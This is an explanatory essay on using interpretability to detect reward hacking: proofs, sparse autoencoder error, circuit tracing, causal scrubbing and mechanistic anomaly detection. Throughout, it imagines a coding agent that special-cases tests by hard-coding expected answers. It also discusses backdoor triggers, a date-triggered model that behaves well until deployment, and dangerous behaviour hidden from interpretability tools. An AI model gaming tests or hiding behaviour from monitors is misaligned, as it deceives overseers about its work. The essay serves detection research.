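An average score doesn't show how a model behaves on inputs that no one sampled. A mathematical proof about the network could cover those inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues (2024) used circuit explanations to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy.

They worked with small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. The simplest way to prove such a model's exact accuracy is to run it on every possible list and count the correct answers. This requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 1,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs has about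 4,700 digits.

An explanation can make the proof shorter. These models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to into the output. If a researcher can show from the weights that the largest number always gets enough attention, and that copying then produces the right answer, the proof can cover a huge group of lists in one step. The researchers wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tried them on models from 151 random training runs, with four list lengths. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. A proof based on a bad explanation is still valid, but the accuracy it guarantees may be far below the model's real accuracy, or even zero.

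The main obstacle was what the paper calls structureless error. To shorten a proof, researchers replace a table of weights with a simple pattern plus a remainder, then have to show that the remainder can't change the answer. If they find no pattern in the remainder and there are too many combinations to check, they have to assume the worst case.

Suppose 100 leftover terms each push the model's output up or down by 0.1. If their directions are independent and random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. In the worst case they all push the same way and the total is 10. If the right answer leads by 3, the leftover terms will almost never change the answer, but the proof still has to cover the case where they do. The excess pessimism multiplies when the output of one step feeds the next. If each step made the estimate three times too pessimistic, ten steps would make it 59,049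 times too pessimistic.

In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They also tried to build proofs from earlier published explanations of the same kind of network, but couldn't obtain any meaningful bound because those explanations, though convincing to their discoverers, left too much out.

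For a coding agent, such a proof would be valuable if it showed that the honest mechanism alone passes the tests on, say, 95% of tasks, whatever the rest of the network does. Special-casing could then turn a fail into a pass on at most 5% of tasks. Proving that the agent earns a high reward would not be enough, since an agent that special-cases every test also earns a high reward. Nobody is close to proving the stronger claim for a large language model. The model has billions of weights, honest solutions to its tasks have no exact mathematical definition, and the proof would have to assume the worst case for every unexplained part of the network.

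## Whether the unexplained part is noise or working machinery

To prove something about a network, researchers have to assume the worst about the unexplained part, but they can also examine that part directly. If it were pure noise, it could not contain the mechanism behind the coding agent's special-casing, because that mechanism has to respond to particular conditions, such as a readable test file. Most of the evidence on whether the unexplained part is noise comes from activations, where researchers can use sparse autoencoders to record exactly what the explanation leaves out.

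### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

An activation in a mid-sized language model is a list of a few thousand numbers, and a single number often seems to reflect several unrelated things. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder takes this list and assigns a strength to each of many thousands of candidate directions, called features. Nearly all the strengths are zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature by its strength and adds up the results. The autoencoder is trained to keep this sum close to the original activation while using few features.

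For the coding agent, the sum might be 3.1 × "Python test file" + 1.8 × "date arithmetic" + 0.9 × "repeated failure". Adding the error term gives back the full activation:

x = Sae(x) + SaeError(x)

Here x is the activation and Sae(x) is the autoencoder's reconstruction. The equation holds for any autoencoder, good or bad, because the error is defined as the difference between x and Sae(x).

An autoencoder has a limited number of features and tends to learn common ones first, so a rarer feature that the model relies on can end up in the error. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. It could list all the London boroughs, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. They also cite a study in which autoencoders trained on general text had no features for refusing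 a request, while autoencoders trained on chat data did. A feature for special-casing tests could be missing for either reason, since it may be rare and the agent may have acquired it in reinforcement learning, on material quite unlike the autoencoder's training text.

### How predictable the error is

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a linear formula could predict the error term from the activation. The formula estimates each number in the error as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. They ran Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 on 300 passages of public text and collected about 247,000 activations. For each of 329 published autoencoders, they fitted the weights on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

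The error was far more predictable than the researchers expected. In the main results, a linear formula accounts for over 90% of the variance in the error's size, or norm, and about half of the variance in the error vector, which has a direction as well as a size. Across models, layers and autoencoders, the figures ranged from 70% to 95% for the norm and from 15% to 72% for the vector.

The autoencoders' reconstructions were about 10% too small, but this shrinkage doesn't fully explain why their error is predictable. If it did, the error would be a scaled-down copy of the activation, and the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured similarity was only about 0.5. Engels and colleagues concluded that autoencoders mostly fail to learn large regions of the activation space.

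They split the error into the part that the formula predicts and the part that it doesn't:

LinearError(x) = b · x

NonlinearError(x) = SaeError(x) − b · x

The matrix b holds the weights that best predict the error. To measure what is still missing after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction, they used

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, Sae(x) + b · x)

where R² is the share of variance that a prediction accounts for and FVU stands for "fraction of variance unexplained". In the middle layers, this quantity stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. To take invented figures, a small autoencoder might leave 30% of the variance unexplained, of which 18 points are linear and 12 nonlinear. A much larger one might leave 22%, of which 10 points are linear and the same 12 nonlinear. If the trend continues, researchers can't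 remove the nonlinear error by building larger autoencoders. The fitted curves suggest that some linear error would survive too.

Larger autoencoders also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. Multiplying the small autoencoder's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted the larger one's well. So if an autoencoder does badly on the tokens where the coding agent chooses between a fix and a hack, a larger one will probably also do relatively badly there.

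The evidence that the two kinds of error differ is weaker. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each kind. The one trained on linear error left about 54% of the variance unexplained. The one trained on nonlinear error left about 59% unexplained, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. The norm of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict, as one would expect if it contained fewer ordinary features that the autoencoder had yet to learn. These differences are consistent but modest. A better method of choosing which features to activate cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Information from earlier parts of the network accounted for at most about 10% of the total error.

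Suppose the special-casing mechanism adds the same direction to the activation whenever the agent finds a readable test file and a hard bug. If the autoencoder has no feature for that direction, the direction ends up in the error, where a linear formula could still detect it. A larger autoencoder, or one trained on more suitable text, might learn a feature for it.

O'Neill and colleagues tried the second option by training autoencoders for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These explained 15–20% more of the variance than general-purpose autoencoders of similar size. A larger share of their remaining error was nonlinear, since they had already captured much of the linear structure. An analyst could similarly train autoencoders on the coding agent's transcripts. This would probably help only if the transcripts contained plenty of hacks, and the autoencoders might still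 miss a mechanism in the nonlinear part.

### How much the model depends on the error

None of this shows that the model uses the error. The usual test is to replace the real activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which removes the error, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text.

A language model gets much worse at predicting text when the part of its activity that an autoencoder leaves unexplained is removed. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features, in which the altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, put the typical drop lower, at the level of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the original's computing power. These drops come from one autoencoder at one layer, and circuit analysis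 usually needs autoencoders at many layers.

Bushnaq thought few people outside the field realized this, because researchers usually report the damage on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because a strong model's last improvements take far more computing power than its first. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, agreed and added that measuring loss recovered against a model with the activation set to zero gives misleadingly large numbers. Nanda accepted the point in principle but said the right curve for converting loss into computing power is hard to find.

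Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part. An analyst therefore can't treat the nonlinear error as harmless noise just because nobody has found features in it.

The damage might still come from putting an unnatural activation into the network, as in the earlier dispute over ablations. Engels and colleagues cite Gurnee's finding that autoencoder errors hurt a model more than random changes of the same size do. This first looked like a defect peculiar to autoencoders, but the excess damage disappeared when follow-up studies compared the errors with steps in the direction of the difference between two real activations. The model is apparently more sensitive to changes in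 directions along which its activations normally vary, and the errors behave like such changes. That counts against treating the errors as random noise, although it doesn't identify what they represent.

### Error nodes in circuit graphs

A circuit analysis has to follow a computation through many layers, so errors can build up. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, addressed this with transcoders, close relatives of autoencoders that use a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features and still had an error of about 21.7%.

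Replacing every MLP in the small model with these features produced a model that picked the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy cases by including only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, but the features alone were still clearly not an adequate replacement for the model.

To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part of each MLP's output back in as an error node, so that the corrected graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. This match isn't evidence that the explanation is good, because the graph would reproduce the output even if the error nodes produced all of it. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in. The graph might show that an error node made the coding agent's `if` statement more likely, but not what the node represents or what produced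 it.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to the important nodes that comes from something other than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt. One sample graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so 39% of the influence on the output started in error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is lower because errors compound. If a fifth of the input at each step came from error nodes, only 64% of the influence along a two-step path would trace back to the prompt.

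These scores come from adding up the strengths of paths in the graph, with negative effects counted as positive. They don't measure the effect of removing the error nodes from the model. The researchers did check the method on features, and the influence of one feature on another fairly closely matched the effect of switching the first one off, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

Analysts also discard many small nodes to make a graph readable, and everything they discard counts as unexplained. For one prompt about an acronym, the trade-off looked like this:

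| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Part of the computation doesn't appear even as an error node. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to that word. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence, and the researchers suspect that it mainly changed where the model attended. This omission is serious for reward hacking because a coding agent that special-cases tests has to get the expected answers from the test file, and whatever directs its attention to them may be the most important step in the hack.

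### Whether training optimizes the noise

*Lurking in the Noise* gives a general reason to distrust whatever an analyst sets aside. In its hypothetical example, a biologist's model of a dangerous bacterium explains 90% of the variation in its protein levels. The biologist dismisses the other 10% as noise, finds no protein that protects the bacterium from heat, and sterilizes everything at 40 °C. The bacterium survives and kills the biologist, because some of its RNA unfolds when warm and triggers the production of protective proteins. This mechanism caused the unexplained 10% of the variation. Evolution had acted on the whole bacterium, including the parts the model left out.

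The essay applies this to neural networks through superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Eight features in three dimensions can't all be perpendicular, so each one slightly disturbs some of the others. The features can be assigned to the corners of one symmetrical arrangement in 2,520 distinct ways, and each produces different disturbances. According to the essay, training will pick an assignment in which the disturbances help, but an analyst who separates the features will regard them as noise. The essay also warns that developers who train a model to look safe to an interpretability tool may push dangerous behavior into the part that the tool misses.

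A reader pointed out a weakness of the analogy in the comments. Evolution selects bacteria for spreading to new hosts, not for killing people. Reinforcement learning likewise selects for reward, and an honest fix earns as much reward as a hack. Even if training has shaped every part of the coding agent, much of the unexplained part could be helping it fix bugs.

Redwood Research considered a similar case in the appendix on causal scrubbing, with a neuron that has to serve two unrelated features. For illustration, suppose the neuron adds the features x₁ and x₂ with weights c and d, then squares the result:

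(c x₁ + d x₂)² = c² x₁² + d² x₂² + 2cd x₁x₂

If the task requires only the two squares, the last term is interference. An analyst can leave it unexplained and replace it with its value on a randomly chosen input. When the features are independent and average zero, this moves the model's errors to different inputs but leaves its average loss about the same. The similar loss shows that the interference was not helping the model.

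Now suppose that x₁ measures how readable the test file is and x₂ measures how hard the bug is. When both are high, the term 2cd x₁x₂ is large and positive, so a later layer could use it as a signal to special-case the tests. The same term would then be part of the hack. Randomizing it would break the signal, and the agent would lose reward on the tasks where it relied on it.

The essay and the appendix are compatible, because the essay explains why interference might be useful and scrubbing can test whether it is. But the test works only if the analyst measures reward, or something close to it, on tasks where the agent hacks.

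Redwood Research also describes how the test can fail. Suppose the interference consists of two equal pieces that always rise and fall together, each with a variance of 1, so their sum has a variance of 4. If the analyst draws the two pieces from different inputs, they no longer move together and the variance of the sum falls to 2. The scrubbed model then has less noise than the real one and performs better than it should, which can hide the loss of a mechanism elsewhere.

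In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a real but tiny network. They trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and calculated how strongly each unit directly affects every other unit, which gave about 331 million connections. They then estimated how much each connection changes the model's output and, for samples of the connections, whether removing one would raise or lower the loss.

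The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to any output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. This contradicts the strongest version of the essay's claim, that training makes every bit of interference useful. However, the connection does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it. Across the network, the connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and the most effective of them had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

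Most of the connections did very little. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Training had apparently dealt with the interference that mattered and left the rest, as one would expect of a process that responds only to the loss. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so further training might have removed some of the harmful connections.

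The experiment can't show whether interference ever becomes useful, because Turner and colleagues define interference as connections that are irrelevant or harmful. They would have counted a connection that began by accident and later became useful as helpful. Their averages also hide variation, since a single connection typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. A connection that raises the average loss could still help the model earn reward on a few tasks.

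Researchers also disagree about where superposition occurs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that the burden of correcting it would probably outweigh the benefit to the network. If so, useful accidents of the kind the essay describes would be more likely in the residual stream than in the neurons.

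### Reading neurons instead of features

In late 2026, several researchers argued that analysts could study a network's own neurons, the units inside its MLPs, instead of using autoencoders. This removes the autoencoder's error term, because the network computes each MLP's output by adding up its neurons' contributions. The unexplained part is then whatever the analyst can't explain about the neurons.

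Researchers had turned away from neurons because so many seemed to do several unrelated jobs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that they misjudged the evidence. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of jobs had grown out of a single idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later detected "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes.

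In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar view by looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds both to a question about password cracking and to one about the Gospels. It promotes "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist, so the pairing is less arbitrary than it seems from the inputs alone. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

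These results improve the description of the explained part, but even a good description of most neurons leaves some of the model's behavior unexplained. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured part of this residual in another Qwen model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, which raised the loss by 2.9%. In the invented example used earlier, with a baseline loss of 7 and a model loss of 2, the loss would rise by 0.058, and the remaining neurons would recover 98.8%. This is the score before anyone has explained what those neurons do. When the researchers used written descriptions to simulate neurons in the range where they fire strongly, the simulations undid 73% of the damage they could in principle have undone.

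The number of neurons to explain also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

Even a small unexplained share can contain many poles. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2–4% of them would be 40,000 to 80,000. The hack also need not involve any of the unexplained poles. The coding agent could special-case tests using only neurons that have clear descriptions, such as "test file", "hard bug" and "start of an `if` statement". An analyst could understand each of these neurons and still miss the connection that makes the first two trigger the third. Finding that connection requires a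 circuit hypothesis, which has its own residual.

Neurons may still be a practical place to look. In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that researchers had deliberately modified. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Some useful information may therefore lie outside the selected neurons, though the labels also gave the classifiers an advantage.

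### Training models with sparse weights

A more drastic approach is to change the model. Turner and colleagues describe work by Gao and others, who trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero. Each unit has few connections, so researchers can trace the small circuit behind a task without first rewriting the activations as features. Making the weights sparser makes the model easier to interpret but less capable, although larger models offer a better trade-off.

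This could shrink the residual, because there are fewer connections for an explanation to leave out. But the benefit applies only to models trained in this way. A developer worried about an existing coding agent would have to train a new one, which might hack differently or not at all. When Drori repeated the work, the circuits were also compact and easy to interpret, but some did not accurately represent what the model was computing.

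## Unexplained loss on particular inputs as a warning sign

Shrinking the residual makes a hack harder to miss. An analyst can also check which inputs the residual affects, without shrinking it. If a circuit hypothesis explains only the coding agent's honest fixes, scrubbing should break its hacks, so each hacked task should show a per-input gap close to 1 even when the average gap is tiny.

This reply to the worry holds only if the hypothesis leaves out the special-casing mechanism and the agent depends on that mechanism to pass the task. The replacement activations must also come from tasks where the agent isn't special-casing. Otherwise, scrubbing might replace one hack's activations with another's and leave the behavior intact. When all three conditions hold, a hacked pass must show a large gap. But a large gap shows only that the hypothesis can't reproduce the agent's success on that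 task, which can also happen when the solution is honest.

### The test step by step

The procedure for the coding agent would look like this:

1. Collect a trusted set of tasks that the agent passed and whose code people have reviewed carefully.
2. Find a circuit hypothesis that explains the agent's success on those tasks.
3. Scrub each trusted task many times, drawing the replacement activations from other trusted tasks, and record the spread of the gaps.
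4. Set a threshold that few or none of the trusted gaps exceed.
5. When the agent earns a high reward on a new task, scrub that run many times, again with replacements from the trusted set.
6. Flag the run if its gap exceeds the threshold.

Nobody has to describe the hack in advance. The analyst can also ignore runs that failed the tests, since those runs earned no reward.

Take the 8,000 passes from the earlier example, of which 7,900 are honest and 100 are hacks. Suppose that scrubbed runs pass 90% of the time on the honest successes and 10% of the time on the hacked ones. The reward recovered is then (7,900 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1) / 8,000, or 89%. The test's accuracy depends heavily on how many times the analyst scrubs each task:

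| Scrubbed runs per task | Flag the task if | Honest successes flagged, out of 7,900 | Hacks flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the run fails | 790 | 90 |
| 5 | fewer than 3 pass | 68 | 99 |
| 20 | fewer than 10 pass | almost certainly none | almost certainly all |

With 20 runs, the binomial distribution gives about a 0.7 in a million chance of flagging any one honest success and about a 7 in a million chance of missing any one hack. The hypothesis separates the hacks almost perfectly even though it recovers only 89% of the reward, which would fail a 99% threshold. The separation depends on the difference between its performance on honest tasks and on hacked ones.

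The example unrealistically assumes that the hypothesis covers every honest success equally well. If 5% of the 7,900 honest successes were unusual solutions, such as fixing a bug by replacing a whole module, and scrubbed runs passed only 10% of the time on these too, the reward recovered would fall only to 85%. But the test would then flag 395 honest runs along with the 100 hacks, so only about one in five flagged runs would be a hack. Scrubbing each task more times wouldn't help, because the gaps on the unusual solutions are real and not sampling noise.

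Whether one hack in every five flagged runs is good enough depends on how the flags are used. A reviewer who reads all 495 flagged runs finds every hack after checking about 6% of the passes. But if the developers automatically withhold the reward from flagged runs, they will mostly train the agent to avoid unusual solutions. The proportion also falls as hacks get rarer. With 10 hacks instead of 100, only about one flagged run in 40 would be a hack.

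### Setting the threshold

The trusted set limits false alarms as long as the new tasks resemble the trusted ones. In an interview with Filan (2023), the alignment researcher Mark Xu estimated that the false-alarm rate would then be about one divided by the size of the trusted set. Suppose the analyst flags only gaps larger than any in a trusted set of 1,000 tasks. If a new honest task comes from the same source, all 1,001 tasks are equally likely to have the largest gap, so the chance of flagging the new one is at most 1 in 1,001. Among 7,900 honest successes, the analyst should expect at most about eight false alarms.

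The guarantee no longer holds when the tasks change. If the trusted set contains only Python projects and the agent starts working in Rust, the gaps could grow on every task even if the agent never cheats.

The analyst also has to allow for measurement noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. The study first estimated how much two measurements of the same circuit could differ because of the choice of test prompts alone. With 200 prompts per version, the median difference was 5.6 percentage points. The study counted a circuit as failing on a new version only if its shortfall exceeded this noise level for both versions. An analyst who skipped this step could mistake an ordinary five-point fluctuation for a new mechanism.

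### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The idea of checking whether a success has its usual explanation comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory. Paul Christiano described it in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its outputs may not reveal it.

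In Christiano's example, several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault or a thief will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to stay. The predicted images are identical in both cases, so the owner can't tell which will happen by looking at them.

The owner does have past cases in which the diamond appeared safe because it was safe. The model's internal workings explain its predictions in those cases. For instance, the model might represent a stable object that reflects light into every camera, and this is the "normal reason" for the images. On a new input, the owner checks whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two video frames, the image stays the same, but the explanation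 fails because no single object persisted from one frame to the next.

For the coding agent, passing tests correspond to the camera images and a working program corresponds to the diamond. Tests normally pass because the agent found and fixed the bug.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or outputs. In Xu's example, a factory might measure its products and reject any that differ too much from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing instead. A model can process a strange input normally, as when it uses its usual method to add two numbers larger than any it has seen. It can also process an ordinary-looking input abnormally, as when a routine bug report triggers the special-casing mechanism.

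ARC states the problem in terms of a function f, which combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the tests pass. On the trusted set, f varies around its average, E[f], and the normal reasons explain that variation. For a new input x\*, ARC asks how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] those reasons also explain. ARC thought "explain" could plausibly be defined using causal scrubbing or its own work on formalizing the informal arguments mathematicians use when they have no proof. Researchers have since tried other definitions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how far the model's handling of two inputs depends on the same parameters. A new input is suspicious if it has little such overlap with any trusted input.

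Whatever the definition, the explanation has to be specific. "The agent edits the code until the tests pass" is true of both honest fixes and hacks, so it would leave no gap on either. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano requires explanations specific enough to distinguish a model that predicts a human face because someone is in front of the camera from one that predicts it because someone will tamper with the camera. These explanations don't have to be short or understandable to people, so the goal is in one respect easier than ordinary interpretability. Christiano still considered finding them the main technical risk in the plan, because there was no simple reason to expect it to be feasible.

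### Taking the least favorable explanation

A success can have many possible reasons, and the analyst may not know which are good. The trusted set may also contain a few hacks. ARC's rule handles both problems by assuming that the bad reasons together account for at most a small share ε of the behavior on the trusted set.

In the simplest version, there are N separate reasons for a pass, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. Any set S of these reasons counts as plausibly good if it explains at least 1 − ε of the passes:

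sum of p_k over the reasons in S ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

The analyst treats a new pass as normal only if every plausibly good set explains it, and otherwise treats it as suspect.

Suppose the passes in the coding agent's trusted set have these reasons:

| Reason the tests pass | Share of trusted passes |
|---|---|
| The agent corrects a faulty line | 70% |
| The agent adds a missing case | 25% |
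| The agent updates an outdated library call | 4.5% |
| The agent writes in the expected answers | 0.5% |

With ε = 1%, a plausibly good set must explain at least 99% of the passes. The analyst can drop only the last reason, since dropping any other would leave more than 1% unexplained. A new pass is therefore suspect if it depends on hard-coded answers and normal if it depends on an updated library call.

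The analyst has to choose an ε that is at least as large as the share of bad reasons and smaller than the share of the rarest good reason they want to accept. If ε is 0.1%, the analyst can't drop the last reason, so the hack counts as normal. If ε is 5%, the analyst can drop both of the last two reasons, so every honest library update becomes suspect.

No such value exists if honest success has too many separate causes. If the agent had 1,000 equally common kinds of honest fix, each would account for 0.1% of the passes. With ε = 1%, the analyst could drop any of them, so every honest pass would be suspect. ARC gives a more extreme example with a billion causes. It regards such false alarms as mild and manageable because a cleaner trusted set allows a smaller ε. The rule also requires sub-explanations to include or omit whole mechanisms. If they could do so with individual cases, the rule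 couldn't distinguish normal passes from abnormal ones.

The rule also explains the 395 false alarms in the earlier example. A hypothesis that recovers 90% of the reward on honest tasks can omit any kind of honest fix that accounts for less than the remaining 10%, and the unusual solutions accounted for 5%.

### Recognizing a bad input when it arrives

The per-input test avoids the much harder problem of inspecting a model for a harmful mechanism that nobody has seen in action. ARC compares the two tasks using backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model along with a trigger that sets them off. In one kind of contest, researchers receive a model and must work out whether it has a backdoor, or even reconstruct the trigger. In the other task, they also receive a new input and only have to decide whether it triggers a backdoor. Christiano expected this to be "radically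 easier".

One reason is the number of possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers. A researcher who has only the model may have to search among them, or else understand the network well enough to find the mechanism without its trigger. When an input contains the trigger, no search is needed and the mechanism is active, so the researcher can compare how the model processes that input with how it processes trusted ones. In the coding example, this comparison took 20 scrubbed runs.

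However, the test gives no warning about a hack that has not yet occurred. Filan and Xu discussed a model that checks the date before every action and behaves well until day 50. Its developers train it only up to day 40, so the check always gives the same result during training, and swapping its activations between trusted inputs changes nothing. A circuit hypothesis in which the check is unimportant could still recover 100% of the reward.

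On day 50 the result of the check changes, and the original model misbehaves. The scrubbed model still receives the check's activation from an earlier day, so it behaves as before. The two models do not differ until the first bad input. Xu would therefore flag any internal value that was constant on the trusted set and later changes.

A warning at that point is early enough for special-casing, because the developers can withhold the reward, examine the run and retrain the agent on that task. If the hack is an irreversible action, such as breaking into another company's computers, the test has to finish before the command runs. The reward arrives only later, so the test would also have to measure something available before the command runs, such as the command's probability. ARC acknowledges that in high-stakes settings even a prompt shutdown may not be enough.

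### How unevenly circuits fail

The per-input test needs a hypothesis that works about equally well on all honest successes. Researchers have found that most published circuits perform very unevenly across inputs.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which three circuits did worst. One was the GPT-2 small circuit that chooses the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Another, in a four-layer model, predicts which parameter comes next in the documentation of a Python function. The last, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a larger number.

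For each circuit, they combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs. They ran the model using the replacement's activations everywhere outside the circuit, then compared the output with the full model's. They measured the difference as KL divergence, which is zero when the two outputs' probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They repeated the test with a million pairs that were more closely matched, for example with the same place and object in both sentences.

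| Circuit | Replacement inputs | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Names | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Python parameters | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Larger number | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Larger number | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

With matched replacements, the worst result for the name circuit was 15 times the mean. The circuit did badly on inputs that looked harmless. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model correctly continues with "Stephen", but the circuit strongly favors "Jacob".

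Seven of the ten worst-matched inputs for this circuit involved a kiss or a necklace, although these were only two of the eight objects in the dataset. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but activate when the sentence mentions something romantic. Such components would be a harmless analogue of the special-casing mechanism, since they are missing from the explanation, rarely active and visible only on certain inputs. However, the researchers had no mechanistic evidence for this idea, and basketballs also appeared among the worst cases.

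The name circuit also did much worse when the replacement sentence could have a different place and object, and the mean rose from 0.59 to 5.15. According to the published explanation, neither affects the choice of name, so changing them should not have made the results worse. Some of what the circuit leaves out must depend on them.

In the Python task, seven of the ten worst results with unrestricted replacements used the same replacement input, a function with a parameter called `file`. The circuit often predicted `file` even though the word did not appear in the function it was completing. A large gap can therefore come from the replacement rather than the input under test, which is another reason to scrub each input many times with different replacements.

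The circuit for choosing a larger number was much more reliable. Its worst cases were easy to explain, because a starting year such as 1694 allows very few correct completions, while a replacement ending in 01 allows nearly all of them. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the model's. The gaps between a circuit and the full model can therefore be spread evenly across inputs, at least for a narrow task.

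uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many samples a reliable threshold requires. Suppose an analyst wants a threshold that at most 1% of honest tasks exceed. With 1,049 independently chosen trusted tasks, the gap at the 99.5th percentile of the sample will be high enough with 95% probability. For a threshold that at most 0.1% exceed, with 99.9% confidence and a narrower margin, the number rises to 31,236. Careful human review of that many coding runs would be expensive.

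### Circuits that miss a model's mistakes

Newer evidence is closer to the case of a rare behavior with its own causes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. On the name task, under mean ablation, the circuits gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. The original hand-built circuit scored about 96% on the usual average measure but reproduced only 15.2% of the mistakes.

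They then searched for the missing parts. On 26,000 new prompts, the model made 225 mistakes (about 0.9%), and the hand-built circuit reproduced 14.2% of them. Adding 63 attention-head outputs at particular positions in the sentence raised this to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In the cases they traced, the added heads changed what the known heads attended to, so the usual name-copying mechanism copied the wrong name. The added heads did not form a separate circuit for making mistakes. A special-casing mechanism might be similarly small, redirecting the agent's normal coding skills toward the test file.

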